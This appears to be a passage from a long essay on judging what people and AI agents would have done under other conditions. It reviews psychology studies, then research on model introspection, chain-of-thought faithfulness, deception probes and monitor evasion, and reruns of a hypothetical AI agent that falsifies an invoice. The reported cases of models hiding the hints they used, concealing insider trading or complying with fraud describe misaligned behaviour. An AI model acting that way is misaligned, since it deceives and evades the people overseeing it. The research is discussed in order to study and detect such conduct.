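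Observers make a related mistake when they explain past behaviour. In 1967, Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked American students to read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimate the writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 (against) to 70 (in favour). When the students believed that the writer had chosen a side, they rated writers of favourable essays at 59.6 on average and writers of hostile ones at 17.4. When they believed that somebody had assigned the side, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9. Believing that the side was assigned halved the gap, from about 42 points to 21, but it should have removed nearly all of it, because a writer who must defend Castro will do so whatever he thinks.

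Jones and Harris's students were in effect judging what the writers would have said if they had been free to choose. The bookkeeper's colleagues may make the same mistake if they know that the manager threatened her and still conclude that she would have falsified the invoice without a threat. Observers do consider circumstances, as the students considered the constraint, but they tend to allow too little for them.

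There is less support for the more general claim, made by Jones and Richard Nisbett in 1971, that people explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by character. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 173 published studies, Bertram Malle found that the average difference between how people explained their own behaviour and other people's was close to zero, at between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on how he measured it. The proposed difference did appear when people explained something bad, and it reversed when they explained something good.

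Malle's result doesn't overturn Jones and Harris's, because he compared how people explain their own behaviour with how they explain other people's, while the students in Jones and Harris's study judged only other people. His result does leave a problem for judgements of blame, which nearly always concern something bad. The bookkeeper will probably mention the threat more than her colleagues do. We can't infer from this alone that she is making excuses or that they are being unfair, because the asymmetry doesn't show which side is closer to the truth.

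### The alternatives that come to mind

An observer who wonders how some harm could have been avoided can imagine changing many things about the story. Kovacevic, Kominsky and colleagues, in *The causal role of counterfactuals in responsibility ascriptions to ignorant agents* (2025), studied whether the change people imagine affects how much responsibility they assign. In one of their stories, Rose parks in a space reserved for people with disabilities, and a man who needs it misses his weekly therapy. In one version, someone has removed the sign, so Rose could not have known the space was reserved. In a second, she would have had to find out by waiting for an attendant, in a third she only had to read the sign, and in a fourth she knew.

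Each participant read one story, completed the sentence "If only…" four times, and then rated how responsible the main character was. The researchers analysed answers from 284 people. When Rose or her counterpart could not have known, the most common first thought was that the information should have been easier to find (46%). When she only had to read the sign, 86% first thought of something she could have done to inform herself. When she knew, 81% first thought of something else she could have done, such as parking elsewhere.

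People held the character about as responsible when she could easily have found out as when she knew, and were more lenient when finding out took effort. Those whose first thought was about the character's own actions also rated her as more responsible. In the researchers' statistical model, this first thought accounted for about a quarter of the effect that the version of the story had on the ratings. This result alone can't show whether the thought or the judgement came first, because someone who already blames the character will naturally think of what she should have done.

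So the researchers ran a second experiment, in which they chose which alternative participants considered. They used only the stories in which finding out took effort, and 346 people supplied usable answers. Some completed a sentence about what the perpetrator could have done to find out, and others one about what the victim could have done. Those who wrote about the victim held the perpetrator less responsible. They did not hold the victim significantly more responsible, so blame did not simply move from one person to the other.

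Everyone in the second experiment had the same facts about the perpetrator, but a one-sentence prompt changed their ratings. Every group got a prompt, so we don't know whether thinking about the perpetrator raised the ratings or thinking about the victim lowered them. Either way, an investigator who opens with "If only she had called the auditor" may get a harsher verdict on the bookkeeper than one who opens with "If only the client had checked the invoice", even though neither sentence is evidence about what she would have done.

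Observers sometimes judge directly what an agent would have done. Kovacevic and colleagues cite work by Lara Kirfel and others on people who deliberately avoid learning an inconvenient fact. Observers tend to infer that such a person would have acted the same way if she had known, which may be why her ignorance excuses her so little. The inference is reasonable if she avoided the fact because she meant to go ahead regardless, but it is wrong for people who avoid a fact because they know it would stop them.

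Observers also consider how hard someone tried and how hard they could have tried. Suppose two people have to lift a crate together, which takes 100 units of force. Ana can produce 100 units and uses 40% of her strength, while Ben can produce 50 and uses 80% of his. Each contributes 40 units, though Ben tries twice as hard, and the crate stays on the ground. If Ana had used 60% of her strength, they would have lifted it, whereas Ben could not have made up the difference even at full strength. This comparison concerns counterfactual effort, meaning what would have happened if someone had tried harder.

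Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues, in *Actual or counterfactual?* (2025), gave 10 language models from three companies a collaborative task of this general kind and asked them to assign responsibility to the participants. They compared the answers with seven existing models of how humans assign responsibility. Humans use both actual and counterfactual effort, but the language models relied mainly on force. The difference appeared when the collaboration failed, but not when it succeeded. A judge who looked only at force would blame Ana and Ben equally, although only Ana could have lifted the crate by trying harder.

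This matters to a firm that asks a language model to decide who was at fault, since it will usually ask about failures. Newer models may behave differently from those that Bigelow and colleagues tested. Agreement with human judgement also doesn't prove that a verdict is right. To judge counterfactual effort, an observer has to know how much more Ana could have done. The crate example stipulates her strength, but nobody can directly observe how much more a frightened bookkeeper could have resisted her manager.

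## What agents say about themselves, and what can be read inside them

The bookkeeper says she would have refused if an auditor had been in the room. She remembers what she was thinking that afternoon and how frightened she was. Her colleagues lack that evidence, so her word seems to deserve extra weight. Psychologists have tested how much weight such claims deserve by asking people to forecast their own conduct and comparing the forecasts with what they did.

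### Forecasts of one's own generosity

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked students to predict what they and their peers would do if given a chance to be generous. In one study, students could give part of their $5 participation fee to charity. According to Cornell University's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001), students expected to give about half and thought others would give about $1.80. Those who faced the real choice gave $1.53 on average. This average is rough because their donations totalled $19.89, which implies that there were only 13 of them.

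*The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) describes other studies from this research group in which the same gap appears. One used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

| Situation | Own conduct, as forecast | Peers' conduct, as forecast | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
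| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Helping to pick up spilled puzzle pieces, alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| The same, in a group of three | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

We can use the daffodil figures to work out how informative a student's forecast is. If 83 of every 100 students say they will buy a daffodil and only 43 buy one, at most 43 of those 83, or 52%, do what they said. So hearing a student say "I will" could raise our estimate of the chance that she buys one from 43% to 52% at most.

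People overrate themselves, and they may also be little better than others at judging whether they are among the likelier ones to act. In one of the voting studies, people's forecasts of their own voting had a correlation of 0.51 with whether they voted, compared with 0.48 for forecasts by peers who had only five pieces of information about each person. For some kinds of conduct, people who know us well predict better than we do. Dunning cites research in which students' roommates and parents were more accurate than the students themselves in predicting how long the students' romances would last.

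The puzzle-piece study comes closest to the question about the auditor because it asked people how a change in the situation would affect them. They thought that being in a group would reduce other people's helping by 22 percentage points but would not affect their own. In fact, being in a group reduced helping by 27 points. Epley and Dunning suggest that people know roughly how often others act decently but are unwilling to use that knowledge to predict their own behaviour. If the bookkeeper does the same, she may be especially bad at judging how an auditor's presence would have changed her behaviour.

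The size of this error varies between cultures. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) reports three studies in which people from collectivist cultures generally predicted their own generosity more accurately than people from individualist ones. At a summer school on Mallorca, for example, children from individualist countries such as Britain gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, while children from collectivist countries such as Spain gave away about as many as predicted.

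### Forecasts of conduct under pressure

The bookkeeper was facing someone with power over her, whereas a student walking past a daffodil stall faces no threat. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, studied women in a position like the bookkeeper's. They asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked three sexually harassing questions, including whether people found them desirable. They then advertised a research job and interviewed 50 other women, who did not know they were in a study. Half of these women got the same three questions among ordinary ones, and the other half got equally surprising but harmless questions.

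68% of the women who imagined the interview said they would refuse to answer at least one of the questions, 16% said they would leave, and 6% said they would report the interviewer. None of the 25 women who were actually asked the questions did any of these things. About a third politely asked the interviewer why he had asked them, but most of those waited until the end.

The forecasts and the interviews involved different women. Those who made the forecasts were younger on average and had not applied for a job. A group of 25 is also small, so if nobody in it refuses, we can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate of refusal is below about 11%. Still, neither point comes close to explaining a difference between 68% and zero.

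Fear may explain more of it. Only 2% of the women who imagined the interview expected to be afraid, while 40% of those who went through it reported some fear. This contrast may be exaggerated, because the first group described their feelings in their own words and the second rated a list of moods. But among the women who were actually harassed, those who were more afraid were less likely to confront the interviewer.

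Ann Tenbrunsel, Kristina Diekmann and their colleagues later repeated the forecasting half of the study with 47 women. According to Live Science's *Would You Stand Up to a Sexual Harasser?*, 83% said they would do something confrontational. *Double victimization* points out that observers often judge a victim by predicting how they themselves would have behaved, and that a bad prediction makes the victim look weak or dishonest. A colleague who condemns the bookkeeper because he is certain he would have refused may be making this mistake.

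Kerry Kawakami and her colleagues studied how people respond to racism directed at someone else. Each participant sat in a room with a white actor and a Black actor. The Black actor bumped the white actor's knee on his way out, and the white actor then said nothing, made a racist remark or used an extreme slur. Afterwards the participant chose one of the two as a partner for a word task. Yong (2009) reports in *People overestimate their reactions to racism* that between 10% and 20% of people who only read about the incident said they would choose the white man, but 63% of those who were there chose him. Watching a video of the incident did not make the forecasts more accurate.

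Published accounts of the experiment give different figures. York University's *Study finds reactions to racism not as strong as we think* also gives 63%, while Yale Alumni Magazine's *Why racial prejudice persists* gives 71% and says that a quarter of those who read about the incident expected to choose the white man. The gap between what people predicted and what they did is large on any of these figures. Choosing someone for a word task doesn't show approval of what he said, and many participants might have picked the white man anyway. But Yong reports that they were, if anything, more likely to pick him after a racist remark than after silence. The forecasters wrongly expected the remark to turn them against him. *Confronting intergroup bias* (Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino, 2019) reviewed research on racism and sexism and concluded that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice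 will affect them.

*To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo, 2012) reports the experiment most like the bookkeeper's case. An experimenter described a study of sensory deprivation that had badly distressed earlier volunteers, and asked each participant to write a message urging other students to take part. Participants could also report him to an ethics committee. Of 149 participants, 77% complied, 14% refused and about 9% reported him. Of 138 other students who were given only a description of the situation, fewer than 4% thought they would comply, and nearly two-thirds thought they would report him.

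Those students also misjudged other people, expecting only about 19% of their fellow students to comply. Dunning advises us to predict our own behaviour by asking what others would do, which works well in the daffodil and election cases but would have helped much less here. The psychiatrists who tried to predict Milgram's results made a similar mistake, which suggests that neither the agent nor an observer is a good judge of how people respond to an authority's demands.

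People can also predict that they will behave worse than they do. *Published in JESP* (Urban, 2024) describes two experiments by Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad, with 1,839 people in Canada and 1,381 in the United States. Some participants had a chance to cheat on a maths task, and others predicted whether they would cheat if given the chance. In both countries, the predictions were too pessimistic by about 0.7 standard deviations. But a different test of dishonesty showed almost no gap between predictions and behaviour. We therefore can't correct every forecast by assuming that people flatter themselves.

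Suppose that 95% of bookkeepers who would have refused in front of an auditor say so afterwards, and that 80% of those who would have given in also claim they would have refused. Then a bookkeeper's claim that she would have refused multiplies the odds that it is true by only 95/80, or about 1.2, because most bookkeepers in both groups make the same claim. If she admits that she would have given in, the odds that this is true rise by a factor of 20/5, or 4. These figures are invented, but the reasoning applies whenever someone has a motive to give one particular answer, as a patient may have when telling a court which treatment she would have chosen.

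### Explanations after the act

The bookkeeper may be better at explaining what she did than at predicting what she would have done. An explanation of an act usually implies something about what would have happened without its cause. If she falsified the invoice because her manager threatened her, we have some reason to think she would have refused without the threat.

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are often wrong about why they acted. In their best-known example, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by features such as the knit, and none mentioned position. When asked whether position could have influenced them, nearly all said no. Nisbett and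 Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with a plausible theory about what causes such behaviour, and that an observer could apply the same theory equally well.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had discovered the effect of position by comparing many people's choices, while each shopper saw only her own. The group result also doesn't show that position influenced every shopper. About 40% chose the pair on the right, compared with the 25% expected if position made no difference. So for every 40 shoppers who chose it, position may have changed the choices of only 15, and the other 25 may have been correct to deny its influence. Their explanations were still mistaken about the stockings, because no pair had a better knit than the others.

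K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon added in 1980 that the accuracy of a report depends on what people are asked to report, and when. People can say fairly accurately what is going through their minds while they work on a problem. They do much worse when asked later about causes they never noticed. By this standard, the bookkeeper is a good source on whether she was thinking about the threat as she typed, but a poor one on whether she would have given in anyway or whether the manager's tone of voice affected her.

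### Do language models predict themselves better than others do?

If someone asks the firm's AI agent whether it would have refused if an auditor had been copied in, it will give a fluent answer. Researchers can test such answers more strictly than they can test a person's, by giving a second model the same behavioural evidence and checking whether it predicts the first model's behaviour equally well. If the first model predicts better, it may have privileged access to its own tendencies, meaning access that an outsider with the same evidence lacks.

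Felix Binder and colleagues trained models further on questions about their own hypothetical replies, such as what the second character of a reply to a given prompt would be. The models then predicted their own replies better than other models predicted them, even though the other models had been trained on the same facts. Binder and colleagues concluded that the models had privileged access to information about themselves.

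*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) gives a different explanation. Models differ in their training data and built-in tendencies, so a model may predict itself well because it resembles itself more than it resembles other models. A woman may likewise predict her twin sister well because they are alike, without any access to her sister's mind. To test this, the researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than we would expect from its similarity to itself.

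Both findings may be right, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and the later study did not. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others. It attributes this to models' access to the concepts they have learned, and says the results do not show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing.

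*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews another experiment, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by guessing. Researchers trained models to make choices according to randomly selected preferences, then asked them in a separate conversation how much weight they gave each consideration. Common sense doesn't help a model guess random preferences, and untrained models' answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the real weights. The trained models reported their weights with some accuracy. But the training may have stored a description of the preferences alongside the preferences themselves, in which case the models were recalling a fact about themselves without observing how they made the choice.

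A stored description of this kind could be enough for someone who only wants to predict the model's behaviour. Relying on it becomes risky when something changes that behaviour without updating the description. The description may also capture a general preference accurately but not help predict what the model would do in an unusual case, such as a large invoice from a frightening manager.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests whether models know their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose each next word. Each of four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether its own temperature was high or low. Other models made the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence alone. A strange sentence suggests a high temperature to any reader, so a model demonstrates privileged access only if it judges its own temperature more accurately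 than other models do. The researchers concluded that models can seem to introspect on this task without meeting that standard.

The best evidence for something like introspection comes from experiments that change a model's internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, added that pattern while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. A model with no access to its internal state could not do this as often, but the rate is far too low for anyone to trust the AI agent's account of why it wrote a particular invoice. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed.

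### Explanations and chains of thought as evidence

An explanation can help an attributor even if it did not come from introspection, because we can check the predictions that follow from it. Suppose the AI agent rejects an invoice for £9,000 and explains that there was no purchase order. If the explanation is accurate, the agent should also reject an invoice for £900 without a purchase order, and accept the original invoice if somebody supplies the order.

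*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this idea to measure how informative explanations are. One model tries to predict how another will answer, with and without an explanation. If it gets 70% of the answers right without the explanation and 79% right with it, the explanation has removed 30% of its errors. A model's own explanations helped the predictor more than explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage could come from a model's access to its own chain of thought, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which did not write one.

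This is a better result for self-explanation than the stockings experiment would suggest. But it is an average over many questions, so some of the explanations may still be badly misleading. It also covers only questions that the researchers thought to ask. An explanation that mentions the purchase order may be correct but leave out that the agent would have accepted the invoice from a more senior manager.

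The chain of thought might seem more trustworthy, because the model writes it before it answers. It resembles the reports that Ericsson and Simon trusted, in which people speak while they are still working on a problem. To test whether a model mentions what changed its answer, researchers add a hint to a question, select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and check whether it mentions the hint in its reasoning.

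In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention the hints they have used. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but *Agentic Large Language Models* still reports that models acknowledge such hints in only a minority of cases. So if the AI agent's reasoning never mentions the manager's seniority, that is only weak evidence that seniority made no difference.

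A model can easily use hints of this kind without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the chain of thought is more revealing when a task is too hard for the model to do without it, because the model then has to write out the steps it relies on. They found that models struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor on such tasks. If the agent had to work out a complicated way to disguise a payment, its plan would probably appear in the text. But the question about the auditor concerns a simple tendency to obey managers, which might never appear there.

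### Looking for the causal basis

If an attributor could find what Lewis called the causal basis of the AI agent's refusals, the underlying property that helps to produce them, she would not have to rely on behaviour that a mask or mimic may have distorted. She could tell an agent that is disposed to refuse from one that writes false invoices but has an external filter that always blocks them. She could also look for the basis before anyone makes a request, because it already exists then.

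As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as its input. It multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w*, and adds up the results together with a constant *b*:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

To build a probe for refusals, researchers collect activations from cases where the model refused and cases where it complied, then adjust the probe's weights until it scores refusals higher than compliance. They then test the probe on cases they did not use for training. If it does well, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of case.

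Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, built probes that used the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict how much each step of the models' reasoning relied on ethical theories such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Another language model scored each step for its reliance on each theory. The probes' predictions were between 14% and 23% closer to those scores than a baseline that ignored the activations, on a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

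That is a modest improvement, and the probes used activations from the end of each step, after the model had written it. They may have detected only which theory the text had just mentioned, not why the model chose it. As Huang and colleagues note, a probe's accuracy alone does not show that the model uses the information.

Researchers can get better evidence of a cause from an intervention, in which they change the activations directly, keep the prompt the same, and see whether the output changes. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pattern of activations that Andy Arditi and colleagues linked to refusal. Removing the pattern made models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more. This fits Lewis's requirement that the basis should help to cause the response.

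Even if adding the pattern makes a model refuse, the pattern may not explain a particular refusal. Adding it may push the model into a state that never arises in ordinary use, just as hypnosis might make the bookkeeper refuse without showing why she refused her junior colleagues. We also can't tell from the pattern's general effect on refusals how strongly an auditor's presence would have activated it. Pierucci and colleagues add that researchers may locate and manipulate a pattern without knowing what it represents. It could represent refusal, danger, disapproval or something people have no concept for, and each might lead to a different prediction about the auditor's effect.

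### Why probes can fail on new cases

Suppose researchers build a probe of the AI agent's activations using the cases in its log, where it refused ten junior colleagues and complied with one manager. A probe that detects whether the agent is about to refuse would classify all eleven cases correctly, but so would one that detects only whether the person asking is junior. If the manager asks again with an auditor in the conversation, the first probe might predict a refusal and the second would not. Looking at activations therefore doesn't remove the problem of underdetermination, because the thousands of new measurements come from the same kinds of situation that the log already covers.

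Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann made a related criticism in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They examined two kinds of probe proposed for detecting whether a model believes a statement. The first kind is trained on statements that people have labelled true or false. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on ordinary statements and tested them on simple negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes often failed, although a reliable detector of belief should handle negation.

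The second kind of probe needs no labels. It looks for a quantity that behaves as the probability of truth should. If *p*₊ is the score for a statement and *p*₋ is the score for its negation, training minimises

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. Both are small when the probe scores either a statement or its negation near 1 and the other near 0. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that truth isn't the only property with this pattern. Whether most people would accept a statement has much the same pattern, so a probe can satisfy the formula perfectly and still measure popular opinion. They thought the probes had failed to show whether language models have beliefs, and that the question was still open.

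Later work has dealt with part of the criticism. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler (2024) found that models represent truth along two directions, one of which reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two, which explains why it fails on negations. By separating the two directions, the researchers correctly classified 94% of simple statements as true or false.

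Probes have also improved at detecting dishonesty in more realistic settings. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) trained one on Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on cases such as a model hiding insider trading. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive replies. The researchers still did not think it reliable enough to defend against deception. On *Liars' Bench*, a collection of test cases that another group published later in 2025, existing methods systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially those that could not be identified from the conversation alone.

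At best, these probes detect something about a model's state in its present situation, such as whether it treats a statement as true or, in other research, whether it can tell that it is being tested. They don't detect what it would do in a different situation. If a probe backed by good evidence showed that the AI agent represented the manager's invoice as false, we could rule out an innocent mistake, but we would still need to find out whether the agent would have acted differently with an auditor copied in.

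### Reading intentions from brains

Neuroscientists have tried something similar with people. In 2007 John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner to decide privately whether to add or subtract two numbers that would appear a few seconds later. A classifier trained on the scans identified their choice with up to 71% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. In a 2008 study by Chun Siong Soon and colleagues, people chose freely between pressing a left and a right button. Brain activity predicted the choice with about 60% accuracy several seconds before they were aware of making it.

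A prediction with 60% accuracy changes even odds to only 1.5 to 1. The classifiers also learned from people who lay still in a scanner and made the same harmless choice many times, and nobody can scan the bookkeeper a hundred times while she decides whether to commit fraud. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would identify only an intention she had already formed, and with no auditor in the room, she may not have formed any intention about what to do in front of one.

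The AI agent is easier to study than the bookkeeper in one important respect. If the firm has kept the exact model and the full text the model received, researchers can run that text through it again, months after it wrote the invoice, and recover very nearly the same activations. Nobody scanned the bookkeeper's brain that afternoon, so her state at the time is lost.

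## Rerunning AI systems under changed conditions

If the firm has kept the AI agent's exact model and the text the agent received on the afternoon of the false invoice, it can rerun the agent under changed conditions as well as recover the model's activations. For example, it can add an auditor to the recipients of the manager's email, restart the agent from just before it read that email, and see whether it refuses. The firm can repeat this test a hundred times, although it has no way to rerun the bookkeeper's decision.

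### How a rerun works

A rerun is another run of the same model from the same starting point, either unchanged or with one feature altered. An investigator first fixes the starting point: the model's parameters, the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls, the files the agent could open, and settings such as the temperature. She then prepares two versions that differ in one respect, such as whether the manager emails the agent alone or copies in an auditor. She runs each version many times, has someone who doesn't know which version each run came from mark it as a refusal or a false invoice, and compares how often the agent refused in each version.

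Suppose the agent refuses in 40 of 100 unchanged reruns and in 85 of 100 reruns with the auditor. Copying in the auditor then raises the refusal rate by about 45 percentage points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The standard error is about 6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33 to 57 points. With similar rates but only ten runs of each version, the interval would run from roughly 7 to 83 points.

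The comparison depends on the unchanged reruns, though they are easy to skip. If the investigator reran the afternoon once with an auditor and the agent refused, she might credit the auditor. But if the agent refuses in 40% of unchanged reruns, it could easily have refused this time without him. Unchanged reruns also show whether the original act was typical, since an agent might write the false invoice in 60 of 100 of them or in only one.

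An investigator can also start reruns from other points in the log. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on investigating AI misconduct, suggests doing this for long runs to find the step that made the difference. For example, the agent might write the false invoice in 5% of reruns that start before it opens the manager's email, 58% that start just after, and 60% that start after it has planned its reply. Reading the email, rather than planning the reply, would then explain most of the increase.

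### What reruns solve and what they leave open

Because of Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference, we had to assume that the bookkeeper was unchanged the next day, or that another bookkeeper was just like her. The firm can largely make such assumptions true for the AI agent, because the model's parameters are the same in every run and nothing carries over from the last run unless someone puts a record of it into the model's text. The refusal rates therefore describe this one system, whereas an experiment with 200 bookkeepers gives an average over 200 different people.

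Each run still has only one outcome. The original run ended in a false invoice, and we may want to know whether the agent would have refused in that same run if an auditor had been copied in. The agent writes the invoice 60% of the time without an auditor and 15% of the time with one, so by the same reasoning as before, the chance that it would have refused is between 75% and 100%.

The firm cannot settle this by replaying the random numbers from the original run, because the result depends on the order in which the agent's software lists the options. Suppose, to simplify, that the agent makes a single choice by drawing a number between 0 and 1. If the software always lists compliance first, the agent complies when the number is below 0.6 without an auditor, or below 0.15 with one. The original number was below 0.6, and a quarter of such numbers are also below 0.15, so there is a 75% chance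 that the run would have ended in a refusal with an auditor. If the software instead lists the likelier option first, refusal comes first when there is an auditor and covers every number below 0.85, so the run would certainly have ended in a refusal.

In each situation, both programs refuse at the same rate. Rerunning them gives different results for the individual run because of a programming detail that has no effect on the agent's general behaviour. It is hard to see why anyone's responsibility should depend on that detail, so for most purposes the rates are more useful.

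Another way to deal with randomness is to set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next word each time. Even then, commercial models are not entirely deterministic, as Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) note in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. This setting can also hide how likely the agent was to choose differently. If an agent facing a single choice has a 60% chance of complying, it will comply nearly every time at temperature zero, and the results will not show the 40% chance that it would not.

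Reproducing the agent's surroundings is often harder than reproducing the model. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an investigator needs at least the full transcript and copies of the files as they were. These may not be enough if the agent used live services outside the firm. It may have looked up the supplier on a website that has since changed, and if the website now returns an error, the agent may respond to that error in the rerun. The post suggests that another language model could simulate the missing replies, but those replies would be guesses.

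The investigator also has to decide how to add an auditor while keeping the afternoon otherwise the same. She could copy him into the email, mention him in the developer's instructions or have him send a separate message, and the agent might react differently to each. Any of these changes may alter more than she intended. An auditor's name in the email could suggest that the firm has already approved the invoice, and the reruns would then measure the effect of approval as well as of being watched.

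Aditya and Gerson's *Why did my model do that* gives an example in which changing one feature at a time would have been misleading. They asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company based in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. The model added a warning about this to the email in 65% of runs, but in none when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

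They then removed possible reasons for the warning one at a time. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of removing any other single reason. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several reasons together. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate once several other reasons were gone. This resembles the case of the two assassins, where the victim would still have died if either one had not fired. If two reasons are each enough to make the AI agent refuse, an investigator who removes only one may wrongly conclude that it had no influence.

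Whether the model added a warning also depended on who would receive the email. It added one in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board and 11% when writing to landlords. The rates were 29% for a reporter and 23% for a regulator, even though either might have been able to act on the ethical problem. Aditya and Gerson take this pattern as evidence that the recipient's financial stake influenced the model. The model's explanations would not have revealed the pattern, because the model cited many motives at once and ethics was not the one it cited most often.

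### Generating scenarios until the evidence is strong enough

An investigator who chooses a few scenarios by hand may choose ones that favour the answer she expects. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) automate part of the choice of scenarios. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. They ask whether the car's program behaved as if it were aiming for a collision.

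They describe the street with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. For any state, a computer can then calculate the chance of a collision under the car's actual program, which we can call p. It can also calculate the highest and lowest chances that any reasonable program could have produced, p_max and p_min. The researchers exclude programs that stop the car when no pedestrian is nearby, since comparing the car with those would be unfair. They define two quantities:

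scope of agency = p_max − p_min

intention quotient = (p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

Suppose the chance of a collision could have been anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and the car's program made it 0.7. The scope of agency is 0.9 minus 0.1, or 0.8. The intention quotient is 0.7 minus 0.1, divided by that scope, which gives 0.75. To score a whole sequence of states, the method averages the quotients and gives more weight to moments when the car had more influence.

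If the average scope of agency is at least 0.5, a quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and a quotient of at most 0.25 counts as evidence of the opposite. If the actual sequence does not meet these conditions, the computer generates five similar sequences, adds them to the average and checks again. It repeats this until the evidence is sufficient or it reaches a limit. In the new sequences, the road may be more or less slippery, the pedestrian may be more or less cautious, and the truck may be absent.

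| Car's program | Sequences examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program, actual sequence only | 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | Undecided |
| First program | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Second program | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Undecided |
| Third program | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of no intention |

In the actual sequence, the car had little control over whether it hit the pedestrian, so even the most careful program might have looked much like a murderous one. The added scenarios gave the programs more opportunity to behave differently. The second program's case remained undecided because its quotient settled at about 0.53, halfway between the thresholds, and more scenarios would probably not have moved it.

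The verdict on the first program relies on one real sequence and twenty imaginary ones. People still decided how slippery the road and how careless the pedestrian could be in the imaginary sequences. Wider or narrower limits could change the average scope of agency, which passed the threshold by only 0.02. The method also uses only imaginary sequences that end in a collision, so it doesn't estimate how often the car would have avoided one.

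Cano Córdoba and colleagues say that the method cannot take account of the agent's beliefs, which is partly why they claim only incomplete evidence of intention. A program that failed to recognise pedestrians might drive much like one that was trying to hit them. The method also needs an accurate model of everything relevant in the surroundings. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), presents the method as a way of examining harm after the fact to help determine responsibility. This use seems realistic for a car on a short stretch of road. It would be much harder for the firm's AI agent, because nobody has a list of every state an office can be in, or of the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

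### Whether moral judgements survive irrelevant changes

Reruns can also test whether a model responds to reasons, by changing a detail that gives it no reason to act differently. If the AI agent refuses a false invoice when the manager mentions the client's loss first and his deadline second, it should also refuse when he reverses the order. Tennant and colleagues applied this idea to moral advice. They compare a model that fails such a test to one that gets 3 + 1 right and 1 + 3 wrong. We can tell that something has gone wrong without inspecting the model's reasoning or deciding which moral answer is correct.

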